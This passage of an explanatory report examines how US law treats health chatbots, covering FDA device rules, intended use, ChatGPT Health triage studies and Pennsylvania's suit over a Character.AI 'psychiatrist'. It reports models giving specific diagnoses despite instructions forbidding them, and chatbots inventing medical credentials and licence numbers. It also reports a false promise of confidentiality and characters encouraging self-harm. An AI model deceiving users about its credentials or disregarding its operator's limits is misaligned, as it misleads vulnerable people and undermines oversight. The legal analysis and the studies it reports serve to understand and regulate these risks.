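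An AI lab that avoids medical marketing would meet the second condition but not the first, because most people who ask a chatbot about a lump have no training in medicine or in the weaknesses of language models. The rule also only exempts makers from registration, and their products can still be devices. A lab could cite the rule as an analogy, but could not rely on it to keep a chatbot outside the definition of a device.

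Under a related rule, given in Innolitics' *21 CFR 862.2050*, general-purpose laboratory equipment is a device if it is intended to prepare or examine human specimens and its maker labels or promotes it "for a specific medical use." A sentence in a catalogue can be enough to meet the labelling or promotion condition, even if the maker hasn't altered the machine.

Laboratory equipment that counts as a medical device is lightly regulated. It belongs to the lowest risk class, and its makers don't have to notify the FDA before selling it or follow most of the quality-system rules. A trained technician, rather than the patient, uses a centrifuge, and the machine doesn't interpret anything. A chatbot that tells a parent whether a child's fever is dangerous interprets symptoms without a trained person involved, so the FDA would have good reason to put it in a higher class. The AI company would then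 have far more to lose from one sentence of marketing than a centrifuge maker does.

### Can truthful speech be evidence of intent?

Under advertising law, a lab can defend a claim by proving that it is true and that the lab had the evidence before making it. That defence doesn't work against a charge of selling an unauthorised device. Even an accurate statement that a chatbot recognises heart attacks is evidence that the lab intends the chatbot for diagnosis. Companies have argued that using such statements as evidence punishes them for truthful speech, which the First Amendment protects.

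Their best-known victory is *United States v. Caronia* (2012). The FDA had approved the drug Xyrem for patients with narcolepsy, and Alfred Caronia, a sales representative, promoted it for other conditions. A jury convicted him of conspiring to introduce a misbranded drug. The federal appeals court in New York overturned the conviction two to one, concluding that the government had prosecuted him for his speech. Doctors could lawfully prescribe Xyrem for those other conditions, and the court held that the government could not criminalise truthful promotion of a lawful use.

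The government replies that it uses speech only to prove intent, as prosecutors do in many areas of law. The Supreme Court allowed this in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), a case about a longer sentence for an assault motivated by race. In its 2021 rule, the FDA borrowed a comparison with aviation law, under which a car becomes subject to regulation only if someone intends it to fly. The owner's announcement that it will fly is evidence of that intent, not the offence itself. The New York court confirmed in 2016 that *Caronia* had left this theory open.

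Prosecutors tested the theory on a medical device in *United States v. Facteau*. William Facteau and Patrick Fabian had been executives at Acclarent, which sold a small sinus spacer. The FDA had cleared it for use with saline, but prosecutors argued that the company intended it to deliver a steroid. In 2016 a jury acquitted the two men of fraud but convicted them of misdemeanours for distributing adulterated and misbranded devices. The trial judge rejected their First Amendment challenge in 2020, and a federal appeals court in Boston upheld the convictions in 2023.

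A product's design can make such a case depend less on speech. The FDA's 2021 rule describes a very similar spacer. Its maker says it is for one liquid, but its holes suit a thicker liquid containing a different active ingredient. Speech would matter more in a case against a general chatbot, because the lab might sell the same software before and after adding a medical claim. The lab could then plausibly argue that the alleged offence was the claim itself.

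The lab would still have difficulty relying on *Caronia*, because that case concerned Xyrem, an approved drug with lawful medical uses. Courts have been less sympathetic to sellers whose products the FDA had not authorised, on the grounds that the speech promoted an unlawful sale. This reasoning is somewhat circular for a chatbot, since the sale may be unlawful only because of the speech. But in a 2019 case about e-cigarettes, a federal appeals court in Washington gave another justification, that premarket review requires companies to substantiate their claims rather than banning accurate ones. Labs could also argue that a chatbot's answers are themselves speech, which the courts in *Caronia* and *Facteau* did not have to address.

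### One paragraph of marketing, changed a sentence at a time

Suppose a lab sells an assistant called Juniper with the following description:

> Juniper is an AI assistant for everyday life. It drafts emails, plans trips and explains difficult subjects. It remembers what you tell it, so you never have to start again. Ask it anything.

Nothing here suggests a medical purpose. "Anything" includes questions about a lump, but also questions about football, so the FDA would need other evidence that the lab intended a medical use. The lab could safely write that Juniper explains subjects "from compound interest to how vaccines work," because describing how vaccines work doesn't diagnose or treat anyone.

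The lab then adds, "Millions of people ask Juniper about their health every week." This is the first useful evidence for the FDA, because it shows that the lab knows about the use and is now encouraging more of it. The case would still be weak, because "health" includes sleep and exercise, and the lab promises nothing about disease here.

The next addition arguably makes Juniper a device: "Upload your blood test and Juniper will tell you what your results mean for you." An encyclopedia could explain haemoglobin in general, but telling a particular woman that her low haemoglobin suggests an iron deficiency is close to diagnosis. Mintz, which takes a narrow view of the FDA's power over general chatbots, accepts that the agency would regulate an algorithm specifically trained on medical information to interpret a patient's data. The lab could respond that Juniper has no such training and only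 helps people understand what their doctors have already measured. It could also try to rely on Congress's exclusions for some software.

Juniper is likely to count as a medical device if the lab writes, "Describe your symptoms and Juniper will work out what's probably wrong." That sentence promises a diagnosis without using the word. More technical wording would not help. The law firm AGG's *AI Claims — Yay or Oy?*, a commentary on an FDA warning letter, advises that words such as "detect," "predict" or "screen" can quickly bring a health product under device rules. King & Spalding's *2025 Device Marketing Enforcement Letters* lists a warning to Exer Labs, which had registered a product as exempt exercise-measuring equipment and then made claims on its website that went beyond the exemption.

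The lab's lawyers now add, "Juniper is not intended to diagnose or treat any disease." The disclaimer contradicts the sentence about symptoms, much as Agena's label contradicted its customer stories, so Juniper would probably remain a device. Deleting the symptom sentence would make the disclaimer more credible, but the offer to interpret blood tests might still make Juniper a device.

Finally, the lab returns to its original four sentences of marketing but changes the product. When a user mentions pain, Juniper now asks about age, pregnancy and medication, then lists possible conditions in order of probability. Juniper's device status is arguable again, despite the original marketing, because engineers would build such a procedure deliberately. If they instead trained Juniper to give general information and refer the user to a doctor without naming a likely condition, the design would support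 the lab's disclaimer.

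## Why do general-purpose chatbots stay outside device regulation?

Juniper's offer to interpret a customer's blood test arguably turned a general assistant into a medical device. Real companies make a similar offer. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude will go through a user's lab results, and the FDA regulates neither as a device. Congress has excluded some health software from the device definition, but those exclusions are a poor fit for chatbots that patients use. The chatbots stay outside device regulation mainly because of how their makers describe them and because the FDA has chosen not to challenge those descriptions.

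### The software that Congress excluded

In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed several kinds of software function from the definition of a device. The exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software can cover an app that suggests an earlier bedtime, but not one that treats sleep apnoea.

The other exclusion that matters here is for clinical decision support, software that helps someone decide how to diagnose or treat a patient. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its guidance on the subject, sets out four criteria, and a function must meet all of them:

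- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from equipment that takes repeated measurements.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, a lab result or a treatment guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
- It lets that professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, instead of relying primarily on the software.

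Each criterion concerns what the maker intends the function to do. A reference tool that shows doctors a list of treatments for high blood pressure, and the guidelines that support them, can meet all four. A chatbot for patients fails the third, however good its answers are. The FDA states in the guidance that software functions giving recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device."

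Many chatbot features would fail other criteria too. The FDA treats any photograph that software analyses for a medical purpose as a medical image, even a holiday photo that happens to show a mole. It counts a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, though a single glucose result from a lab is medical information. The FDA also rules out urgent decisions under the fourth criterion, because a doctor in a hurry has no time to check the software's reasoning and is more likely to follow it blindly.

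A chatbot that fails the exclusion is still a device only if its seller intends it for diagnosis, treatment or another purpose in the general definition. The FDA's sentence about patients concerns software meant to recommend care, and a lab can deny that its chatbot is meant for that. The guidance also isn't binding, so a court would start from the statute.

### What changed in January 2026

On January 6, 2026, the FDA revised its guidances on decision support and on general wellness products. It reissued the decision support guidance on January 29.

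The main change to the decision support guidance concerns software that gives a doctor one answer instead of a list. Under the 2022 guidance, a single specific output clearly failed the third criterion, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). The FDA still holds that a specific output or directive fails, but it now offers enforcement discretion, meaning it will not enforce the rules that apply to a single-answer function if only one option is clinically appropriate and the function meets the other criteria.

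The FDA's examples show how narrow this is. A program may recommend a particular antibiotic for a doctor to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. A program may also estimate a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. But if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours, it remains a device the FDA intends to oversee.

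Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, presented the revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation. The law firm Covington (2026) found some helpful clarifications but no fundamental deregulatory shift. Covington's conclusion is clearly right for patients' chatbots, since the new discretion covers only tools for professionals.

A lab's hospital products could benefit more. A model that reads a patient's symptoms and lab values may now give a doctor a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. But the FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the algorithm, including whether its data represent the doctor's patients. That is difficult to provide for a model trained on an enormous, mixed collection of text. Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026) advises companies to expect device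 oversight where a language model is a black box.

The wellness guidance covers low-risk products whose makers intend them only for general health. Its 2026 version is more permissive toward wearables that estimate measurements such as blood pressure without piercing the skin. These devices may notify a user that a professional evaluation could be helpful, but they may not diagnose anything.

In 2025, the FDA warned the wristband company WHOOP over its blood pressure feature. Innolitics' *2026 Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidance Updates* (2026), a consultancy's comparison of the old and new guidance, notes that the agency objected to a gauge with coloured target zones as well as to "medical-grade" marketing. Advisers disagree about whether the new guidance would cover WHOOP's feature. Orrick thinks companies can structure such features to fit the new policy, while Innolitics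 reads the guidance as deliberately excluding WHOOP's case.

A chatbot limited to sleep, stress and exercise could fit the wellness policy. The developer of a general chatbot can't promise that limit, because the user chooses the subject and may move from tiredness to chest pain in one message. Innolitics warns that a disclaimer won't help much if a wellness chatbot routinely gives advice on managing a disease. It recommends that developers block answers on diagnosis and medication doses, but doing so in a general assistant would make it less useful to many of the people who now rely on it.

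On the day the guidances came out, Makary spoke on Fox Business about software that simply provides information, "like ChatGPT or Google." "We're not going to outrun that lion," he said, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. He added that the FDA would not shut a product down over one inaccurate result but would guard against major safety concerns.

Makary was candid about the practical problem, but his remark is a weak statement of the law. Congress wrote no exclusion for software that "provides information," a category that would include diagnoses. A television interview also doesn't bind the FDA, and by August 2026 Makary had left and Kyle Diamantas was acting commissioner.

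### ChatGPT Health and Claude's health features

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health the day after Makary spoke. American users can connect their medical records through the company b.well and add data from Apple Health, the lab-testing service Function and several diet and fitness apps. OpenAI suggests questions such as "How's my cholesterol trending?" and offers to summarise a user's blood tests before an appointment. It keeps health conversations, files and memories separate from the user's other chats. At first it admitted a small group of users and opened a waiting list for the rest.

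OpenAI's disclaimer appears in both the announcement and the terms. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the terms state that the product is not intended for diagnosing or treating "any health condition." In the announcement, OpenAI also promises "support that people can trust" and describes two years of work with doctors, who gave feedback on the model's answers more than 600,000 times. OpenAI says this feedback shaped how urgently the model encourages people to see a clinician.

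The figures on health use describe ChatGPT as a whole, not the new feature. OpenAI counted 230 million people a week by analyzing conversations with identifying details removed. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) reports more than 40 million a day. Together, they imply that the average person in this group asks about health on a little over one day a week (40 million × 7 ÷ 230 million ≈ 1.2). "Health" here includes wellness, so the figures don't show how many people were describing symptoms or deciding whether to see a doctor.

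Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare on January 11, with consumer features close to OpenAI's. Subscribers can give Claude access to lab results, health records and wearable data through Apple Health, Android Health Connect, Function and the records service HealthEx. Both companies say they don't train their models on this data. Both also disclaim diagnosis and treatment and refer users to professionals for personal guidance. Neither has a clinician review the answers as the chatbots give them.

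The Claude product also includes tools for health care organisations, which connect the model to Medicare's database of coverage decisions, the standard diagnosis codes and PubMed, an index of medical research. Staff can use them to check whether an insurer will pay for a treatment or to draft an appeal. OpenAI sells its equivalent separately as ChatGPT for Healthcare. Checking insurance cover is administrative work, and the Cures Act also excludes software for running a health facility, so these tools raise fewer questions about device regulation than an offer to explain a patient's scan.

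Under device law, the two consumer products are in nearly the same position. OpenAI has probably given the FDA slightly more basis for treating its product as a device, because it built a separate space, named it Health and described how doctors had shaped the model's advice. OpenAI also suggests that users move health conversations there if they start them in ordinary ChatGPT.

### Is ChatGPT Health already a device?

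Martin and Peile argue in an essay for the Petrie-Flom Center that ChatGPT Health is a medical device. They point out that one diagnostic function is enough to bring a product under FDA regulation, so ChatGPT Health's diet and insurance features don't exempt it. They expect people to consult it about a lingering cough or a worrying blemish to save the time and cost of seeing a doctor. They also treat the missing guardrails as a deliberate design choice, and therefore as evidence of what OpenAI intends.

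On the opposing view, a product's purpose is whatever its seller says it is. Regulation roughly works this way in practice. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) states that the FDA does not regulate most language models because their makers disclaim medical advice.

Neither view quite fits 21 CFR 801.4, the regulation on intended use. Under that rule, intended use depends on objective intent, so a disclaimer can't settle it. But the argument from missing guardrails would also cover a search engine or a home medical encyclopedia, since nothing stops people from using those to diagnose themselves. Martin and Peile also give little evidence about what ChatGPT Health does when someone describes a blemish.

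The FDA would have a stronger argument if it relied on what OpenAI built into the product. Doctors helped shape how urgently the model tells people to seek care, which is close to triage, the sorting of patients by how soon they need treatment. OpenAI also invites users to supply their records to personalise the answers, and it steers health conversations into the feature. The FDA could establish all of this from OpenAI's announcement, without guessing at the company's motives from how people use the product.

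OpenAI could reply, as Juniper's maker might, that ChatGPT only explains existing results and sends people to doctors rather than replacing them. That defense is fairly strong for a cholesterol level but much weaker when a user describes chest pain and the model advises waiting until tomorrow. The FDA could probably make a respectable case against that function without claiming that ChatGPT is a device in unrelated uses, such as writing poems.

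Martin and Peile go further and argue that the FDA should be obligated to act. Courts are unlikely to force it to. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death-row prisoners asked the FDA to stop states from carrying out lethal injections with drugs it had not approved for that purpose. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. An advocacy group that wanted the FDA to regulate ChatGPT Health would face the same obstacle.

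### Can instructions keep a model from acting like a device?

A lab might try to keep its chatbot out of the device category by telling the model to avoid device-like advice. Weissman and colleagues tested this with 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama 3. They told each model that it was a decision support tool in a doctor's office, that the FDA had not authorised it, and that it must therefore not give specific diagnoses or directives, especially in an emergency.

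The researchers then posed questions from five areas of medicine. In each, they first asked about preventive care for a hypothetical patient and then described an emergency, such as a cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose. Finally, they added a plea from a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do. They ran every sequence five times, giving 25 answers per model for each type of request.

When asked about preventive care, both models followed the instruction, although Llama 3 sometimes began a device-like answer before replacing it with a refusal. In the emergencies, all of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama 3's included a specific diagnosis or treatment. Adding 48 examples from the FDA's guidance to the instructions did not change the overall rates in the emergencies. The models had usually given such advice before the intern's plea.

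In some of these cases, the chatbot gave the right advice. For an opioid overdose, GPT-4 told the user to call the emergency services and give naloxone, which is what a bystander should do. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, but that is hard to reconcile with their example of Llama 3 suggesting aspirin for an acute stroke. Doctors normally scan the brain first, because aspirin can make a bleed worse.

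The experiment is limited evidence about today's chatbots. The models are old, the imagined user worked in a clinic, and a lab has stronger methods than a written instruction, including further training and a separate filter on answers. The researchers also applied the FDA's 2022 guidance, which has since been revised. Under the 2026 revision, the emergency answers still wouldn't qualify for the exemption, because the FDA continues to exclude urgent decisions.

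Output alone doesn't establish intended use either. A model can give device-like advice against its maker's wishes, as these models did against the researchers' instructions. But once a lab knows its instructions fail, it has a harder time using them as proof of what it intends. Weissman and colleagues suggest that the FDA may need a new kind of authorisation for "generalized" decision support, though they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how best to assess a product with such a broad use.

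### How ChatGPT Health handled emergencies

Two days after ChatGPT Health launched, a team led from the Mount Sinai hospital system in New York began testing its triage. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used 30 medical scenarios, each written once with symptoms and history alone and once with findings such as lab results. The team also varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care, and whether the message included a remark such as a friend's reassurance that the symptoms were nothing serious. They tested 16 variations of each of the 60 cases, collecting 960 answers between January 9 and 11, when the product ran on a reasoning version of GPT-5 mini.

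Three doctors rated the urgency of each case on a four-step scale, from staying at home to going straight to an emergency department. ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the doctors did in 33 of its 64 answers to clear emergencies (51.6%, the figure that made headlines). Asthma attacks accounted for 28 of those errors. One asthma answer described a mildly raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor breathing, but not as proof of respiratory failure.

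The other five errors concerned diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, and all five occurred when the message included lab results. Overall, such findings made the model more accurate. In the emergencies, though, it made slightly more errors with them (18 out of 32) than without them (15 out of 32). That difference could easily be due to chance, but it is worth testing on more cases because access to lab results is one of the main attractions of ChatGPT Health.

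The model did better on well-known emergencies. It recommended the emergency department in all 128 answers about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis or a torn aorta. For minor complaints, it recommended more care than necessary in 83 of 128 answers, usually a routine visit to a doctor.

The researchers also found that the banner directing people to a suicide crisis line appeared inconsistently. In one scenario, a 27-year-old had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also contained normal lab results, which do not make suicidal thoughts less dangerous.

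An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the study did not represent how people actually use ChatGPT, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). The study's multiple-choice format does affect the results. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same four emergency cases, without the 16 variations, to six other models. The models recommended too little urgency in 17% of answers with the original format and in 50% when they could reply in ordinary prose. In every prose error, the model advised same-day care, which the graders counted as falling short of an immediate trip to the emergency department.

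The 51.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the share of real emergencies ChatGPT Health would miss. However, Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test the product itself because OpenAI did not offer it in Australia. The answer format also doesn't explain the missing crisis banner, since the format was the same with and without lab results.

According to the study's methods, ChatGPT Health gave a triage level in all 960 cases. This matters more to the device question than the error rate, because a tool that sorted every patient correctly would still be performing triage. OpenAI could have trained the model to decline. The researchers had told it to choose a level, so its answers don't prove what OpenAI intended, but they do show that the disclaimer had little effect on the product's behaviour. Ramaswamy and colleagues call such products de facto triage tools and suggest that they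 may need safety evaluation before launch, as medical devices do.

Keeping a chatbot off the market until it passes also has a downside. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that "the need for these tools is real," given how limited access to health care is. For someone who cannot get an appointment, the alternative to the chatbot may be no advice at all.

### UpDoc and the advantage of a narrow purpose

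A company can ask the FDA to authorise a product with one defined medical use. UpDoc, one such product, reportedly received clearance in December 2025. If UpDoc relies on generative AI, its clearance seems to conflict with the Congressional Research Service and MedTech Dive, which found no authorised device that did.

Both accounts could be correct if the function the FDA cleared does not depend on generative AI. For example, a product might use fixed rules to make a medical decision and use a language model only for functions outside the FDA's review. The reported clearance is therefore weak evidence that the FDA has authorised a generative chatbot. According to the FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), the agency had not authorised any AI-enabled device for mental health by November 2025, although companies were already offering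 "AI therapists."

The FDA can review software with a narrow purpose because the agency can ask who the patients are, what information the software receives and what happens when the software is wrong. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) warns that the agency may struggle to classify a device whose intended use is not well defined. It also states that general models are typically not intended as devices, though other companies may build devices from them.

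A start-up that offers to help patients with one disease therefore has to prove that its product is safe, while a lab whose general chatbot answers the same patients' questions does not, even though the start-up's product may be safer.

### The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA's discussion paper of August 18, 2026, concerns generative AI products that are already devices. It proposes to judge the risk of each function on two axes, which Lenz (2026) describes in *Regulating a Moving Target*. The first is whether the software gives information without directing anyone, directs someone to act, acts under a professional's supervision, or acts entirely on its own. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

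Explaining what haemoglobin is would fall at the low end of both axes. Telling a patient to stop taking a heart medicine would be directive, and the consequences could be severe. Software that changed the dose itself, with no doctor involved, would be at the high end of both. A specialised product may occupy one small area of this grid, but a general chatbot could move across much of it in a single conversation. The FDA would have to decide whether to regulate the chatbot by its most dangerous answer or find a way to treat its functions separately.

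The FDA also suggests that software for patients may need stricter controls, because people without medical training may not notice a wrong answer, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Covington points out that the agency has not explained how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes, or how much evidence it would expect at each point on the grid.

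The FDA is considering a competency assessment for devices before sale, modelled loosely on the training and licensing of doctors. The first stage, benchmarking, would test the device's clinical knowledge and safety on fixed sets of tasks. The second, clinical confirmation, would test how it performs in more realistic conditions. For this stage, a manufacturer could run the device on real patients' past records, have it work silently alongside clinicians, let it talk to actors playing patients, or conduct a prospective clinical study.

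The second stage is needed because, as the Oxford trial by Bean and colleagues showed, a model's score on written cases may be a poor guide to how well people do with its help. Lenz sees the two stages as ordinary device testing under new names. She also finds a gap in the proposal, because a manufacturer has to set a passing standard before testing and the FDA doesn't discuss how to write one for software that may answer the same question differently each time.

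A start-up that builds a symptom checker on a lab's model has to show that the symptom checker works, because the FDA would review the finished product. If the lab has filed information about its model with the FDA in a "master file", the start-up can cite that file in its application with the lab's permission. The start-up would also need to find out when the lab changes the model, perhaps through a contract or technical controls. A lab that sold its own medical chatbot would be the manufacturer, so it could not leave the testing to anyone else.

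The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This would suit products that change often, but patients would bear some of the risk while evidence was being collected. Lenz writes that the FDA has suggested similar trades for other devices but has been reluctant to make them in practice.

The FDA states on its page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and that it does not consider whether its ideas would need new legal powers. The grid applies only to devices, so a lab cannot use it to find out whether its chatbot needs authorisation.

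After the comment period closed, Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, health care providers and device companies had submitted hundreds of comments. The groups of doctors and hospitals whose lobbying Vaidya described want developers to be responsible for safety and performance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include companies that supply general models, supports the two axes but asks the FDA to refine them and to make clear that "device" excludes software outside the legal definition (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026).

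The FDA could easily grant both requests, since one concerns who is responsible for a device and the other concerns what counts as a device. Developers would then have more obligations for products with a declared medical purpose but no new ones for general chatbots, which would give them even more reason not to declare a medical purpose.

Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance years after that. In the meantime, it set some policy through decisions on individual products. It could do the same for generative AI, but only if a company asks it to authorise a medical use.

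## What if the chatbot itself claims to be a doctor?

A company can keep medical claims out of its marketing and still sell a chatbot that makes them in conversation. The FTC and FDA have mostly dealt with words that people wrote, such as labels, websites and sales pitches. Several US states now argue that when a chatbot tells a user it is a licensed doctor, the company that runs it is responsible for the statement.

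### Whose words are they?

A Canadian tribunal considered a simple version of this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after travelling, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed. It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and ordered a small payment. The decision doesn't bind American courts, but few people would expect a different result if the same mistake had been on an ordinary web page.

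American companies have a further defence in Section 230, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for content that other people provide. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against Character Technologies tries to pre-empt this defence. The company runs Character.AI, where people talk to AI characters that they or other users have created. Kentucky argues that because the company designed and trained the underlying model, what the characters write is the company's own content.

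That argument is stronger for some words than for others. On Character.AI, a user can write a character's name and description, and the model writes the character's side of the conversation. If a user labels a character "doctor," the label looks like content from someone else. If the model then makes up a medical school and a licence number, it is much harder to say the user provided them.

A state can also use a chatbot's output as evidence without deciding who authored it. Character.AI's website stated that the product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others." A conversation in which a character encourages self-harm is evidence that this assurance was misleading, although the company could reply that "should" expressed a goal. This approach uses ordinary deception law and works only against a company that has given some assurance.

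### Pennsylvania and the psychiatrist called Emilie

Pennsylvania's Department of State and State Board of Medicine relied on the chatbot's own words when they sued Character Technologies in the state's Commonwealth Court on May 1, 2026. The case rests on one investigator's test, described in the department's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026).

The investigator opened a free account from Harrisburg, created a character to represent himself and searched the site for "psychiatry." Many characters came up. He chose "Emilie," whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by April 17, 2026.

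The investigator told Emilie, a chatbot character, that he felt sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. Emilie mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether Emilie could assess if medication might help, the character replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor." Emilie claimed to have studied at Imperial College London, to have practised for seven years and to be registered in Britain as a specialist in psychiatry. When the investigator asked about Pennsylvania, Emilie claimed to be licensed there too, mentioned a stint in Philadelphia and gave an invalid licence number.

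Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act prohibits anyone without a licence from practising medicine. It separately prohibits them from purporting to practise it or presenting themselves as authorised to, for example by using a title such as "physician." The state alleges that Character Technologies broke the Act when its chatbot Emilie used the title of psychiatrist and gave a false licence number.

The state does not have to show that Emilie's advice was bad or that anyone was hurt, because the Act lets a court stop unlawful practice without proof of individual injury. If the court finds a violation, it must order the defendant to stop until licensed, and software cannot get a licence. The petition asks for such an order and no money. The Shapiro Administration said in its announcement that it was also seeking a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continued.

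Character Technologies argues in its defence that its characters are fictional and carry disclaimers. In December 2024 it announced a more prominent reminder in every chat that the characters are not real people. According to Kentucky's complaint, the company decided not to ban characters called "psychologist," "therapist" or "doctor," and instead strengthened a warning not to rely on them for professional advice.

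The fiction defence has some force. An actor who plays a surgeon on television isn't practising medicine, and "You are her patient" reads like the opening of a scene. The investigator even created a character of his own to play. Brown also notes in *No AI Law, No Problem*, a commentary for the law firm Duane Morris, that a user had created Emilie.

But a television surgeon cannot answer a viewer who describes his own depression. The investigator asked about his home state, as a real patient might to check whether the doctor was genuine, and Emilie answered with a specific falsehood. A general notice that characters are fictional doesn't help much when the character contradicts it. The defence therefore seems to work better for Emilie's description than for the licence number.

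The company might also argue that the First Amendment protects what its characters write. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, so a false claim to a credential doesn't automatically lose constitutional protection. The justices were more willing to allow restrictions on lies told to obtain money or other benefits. Pennsylvania can also point to a recent federal appeals decision that upheld New Jersey's licence requirement for out-of-state doctors who see patients by video. Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule* reports that the court placed the requirement in a centuries-old tradition of regulating medicine and did not apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. That case involved real doctors treating patients, so it doesn't settle whether a company practises medicine when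 its software role-plays as a doctor.

Other chatbots have behaved like Emilie. In *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, White (2026) listed ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots for the news organisation Spotlight PA. Characters on five services (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when asked. In some cases, the reporter first had to create the doctor by writing a description. A company has a better excuse when the user created the doctor, but the test suggests that these models readily invent credentials to stay in character.

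### A bankruptcy before a ruling

No court appears to have ruled on Pennsylvania's theory. On October 12, 2026, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. The company wrote in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind the platform down if nobody made a suitable bid to keep it running.

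Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits, but US law makes an exception for governments enforcing their regulatory powers. Pennsylvania could therefore continue to seek its order. Kentucky could also continue its case, but would have to collect any money through the bankruptcy process. If the platform closes, an order against it would have little effect except as a precedent.

On October 14, a coalition of attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale had to address Character.AI's safety and privacy problems. Their notice also mentioned chatbots that pose as doctors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They did not yet object to a sale. By the end of November, 42 attorneys general were trying to stop an auction scheduled for December 1, according to Hong's *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026). The proposed $10 million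 deal put no privacy limits on the buyer.

The sale also made another character's promise of confidentiality more important. In tests by two consumer groups, the character posed as a therapist and wrote that "anything you share here stays just between you and me." Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, found the exchange in the attorneys general's notice. A false promise like this can lead a user who has already been misled by a false licence number about who is giving the advice to disclose things that the company may later sell.

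### Kentucky, Texas and a letter to the labs

Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its two founders on January 8, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes it as the first state lawsuit over harm from a chatbot. Most of the suit concerns children's exposure to sexual content and encouragement of self-harm. In an October filing, Kentucky alleged that some characters had advised users to cut, starve or kill themselves (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*).

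The complaint also alleges that characters calling themselves psychologists, therapists and doctors gave minors mental health advice. Kentucky compares this with public statements by people at the company, including co-founder Noam Shazeer's prediction in January 2023 that the product would be "super super helpful to people who are lonely or depressed." A lab that made such a prediction about its assistant would face the usual questions about puffery and evidence, whatever the assistant said about itself.

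Kentucky can seek up to $2,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection statute and up to $25,000 for each violation of an injunction. At $2,000 each, 5,000 wilful violations would bring $10 million in penalties, the same amount as the proposed deal for the company's assets.

In August 2025 Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton, who had settled with Pieces Technologies the year before, opened an investigation into Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio, a tool for creating chatbots. He was concerned that the companies had misleadingly presented chatbots as mental health tools, and that some chatbots had impersonated licensed professionals. Meta replied that it labels its chatbots as AI and tells users that the chatbots are not licensed professionals.

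In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They asked for stronger safeguards against "delusional" outputs and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The letter creates no new duties, but a company that received it would find it harder to claim later that it didn't know about the problem. That could matter under a statute such as Kentucky's, which penalises wilful violations.

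### Laws about titles and AI therapy

Pennsylvania is suing under a statute written for people, so its suit is a poor target for the federal campaign against state AI laws. Other states have passed laws that mention AI directly, and three of those laws restrict quite different things.

| Law | What it bans | Who enforces it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 489, in force since January 2026 | Restricted professional titles in an AI system's advertising or functions; wording that implies a licensed human is providing the care | The licensing board for the profession | Injunctions and existing penalties for misusing titles; each prohibited use counts separately |
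| Illinois therapy law (2025) | Offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional provides it | The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation | Up to $10,000 per violation |
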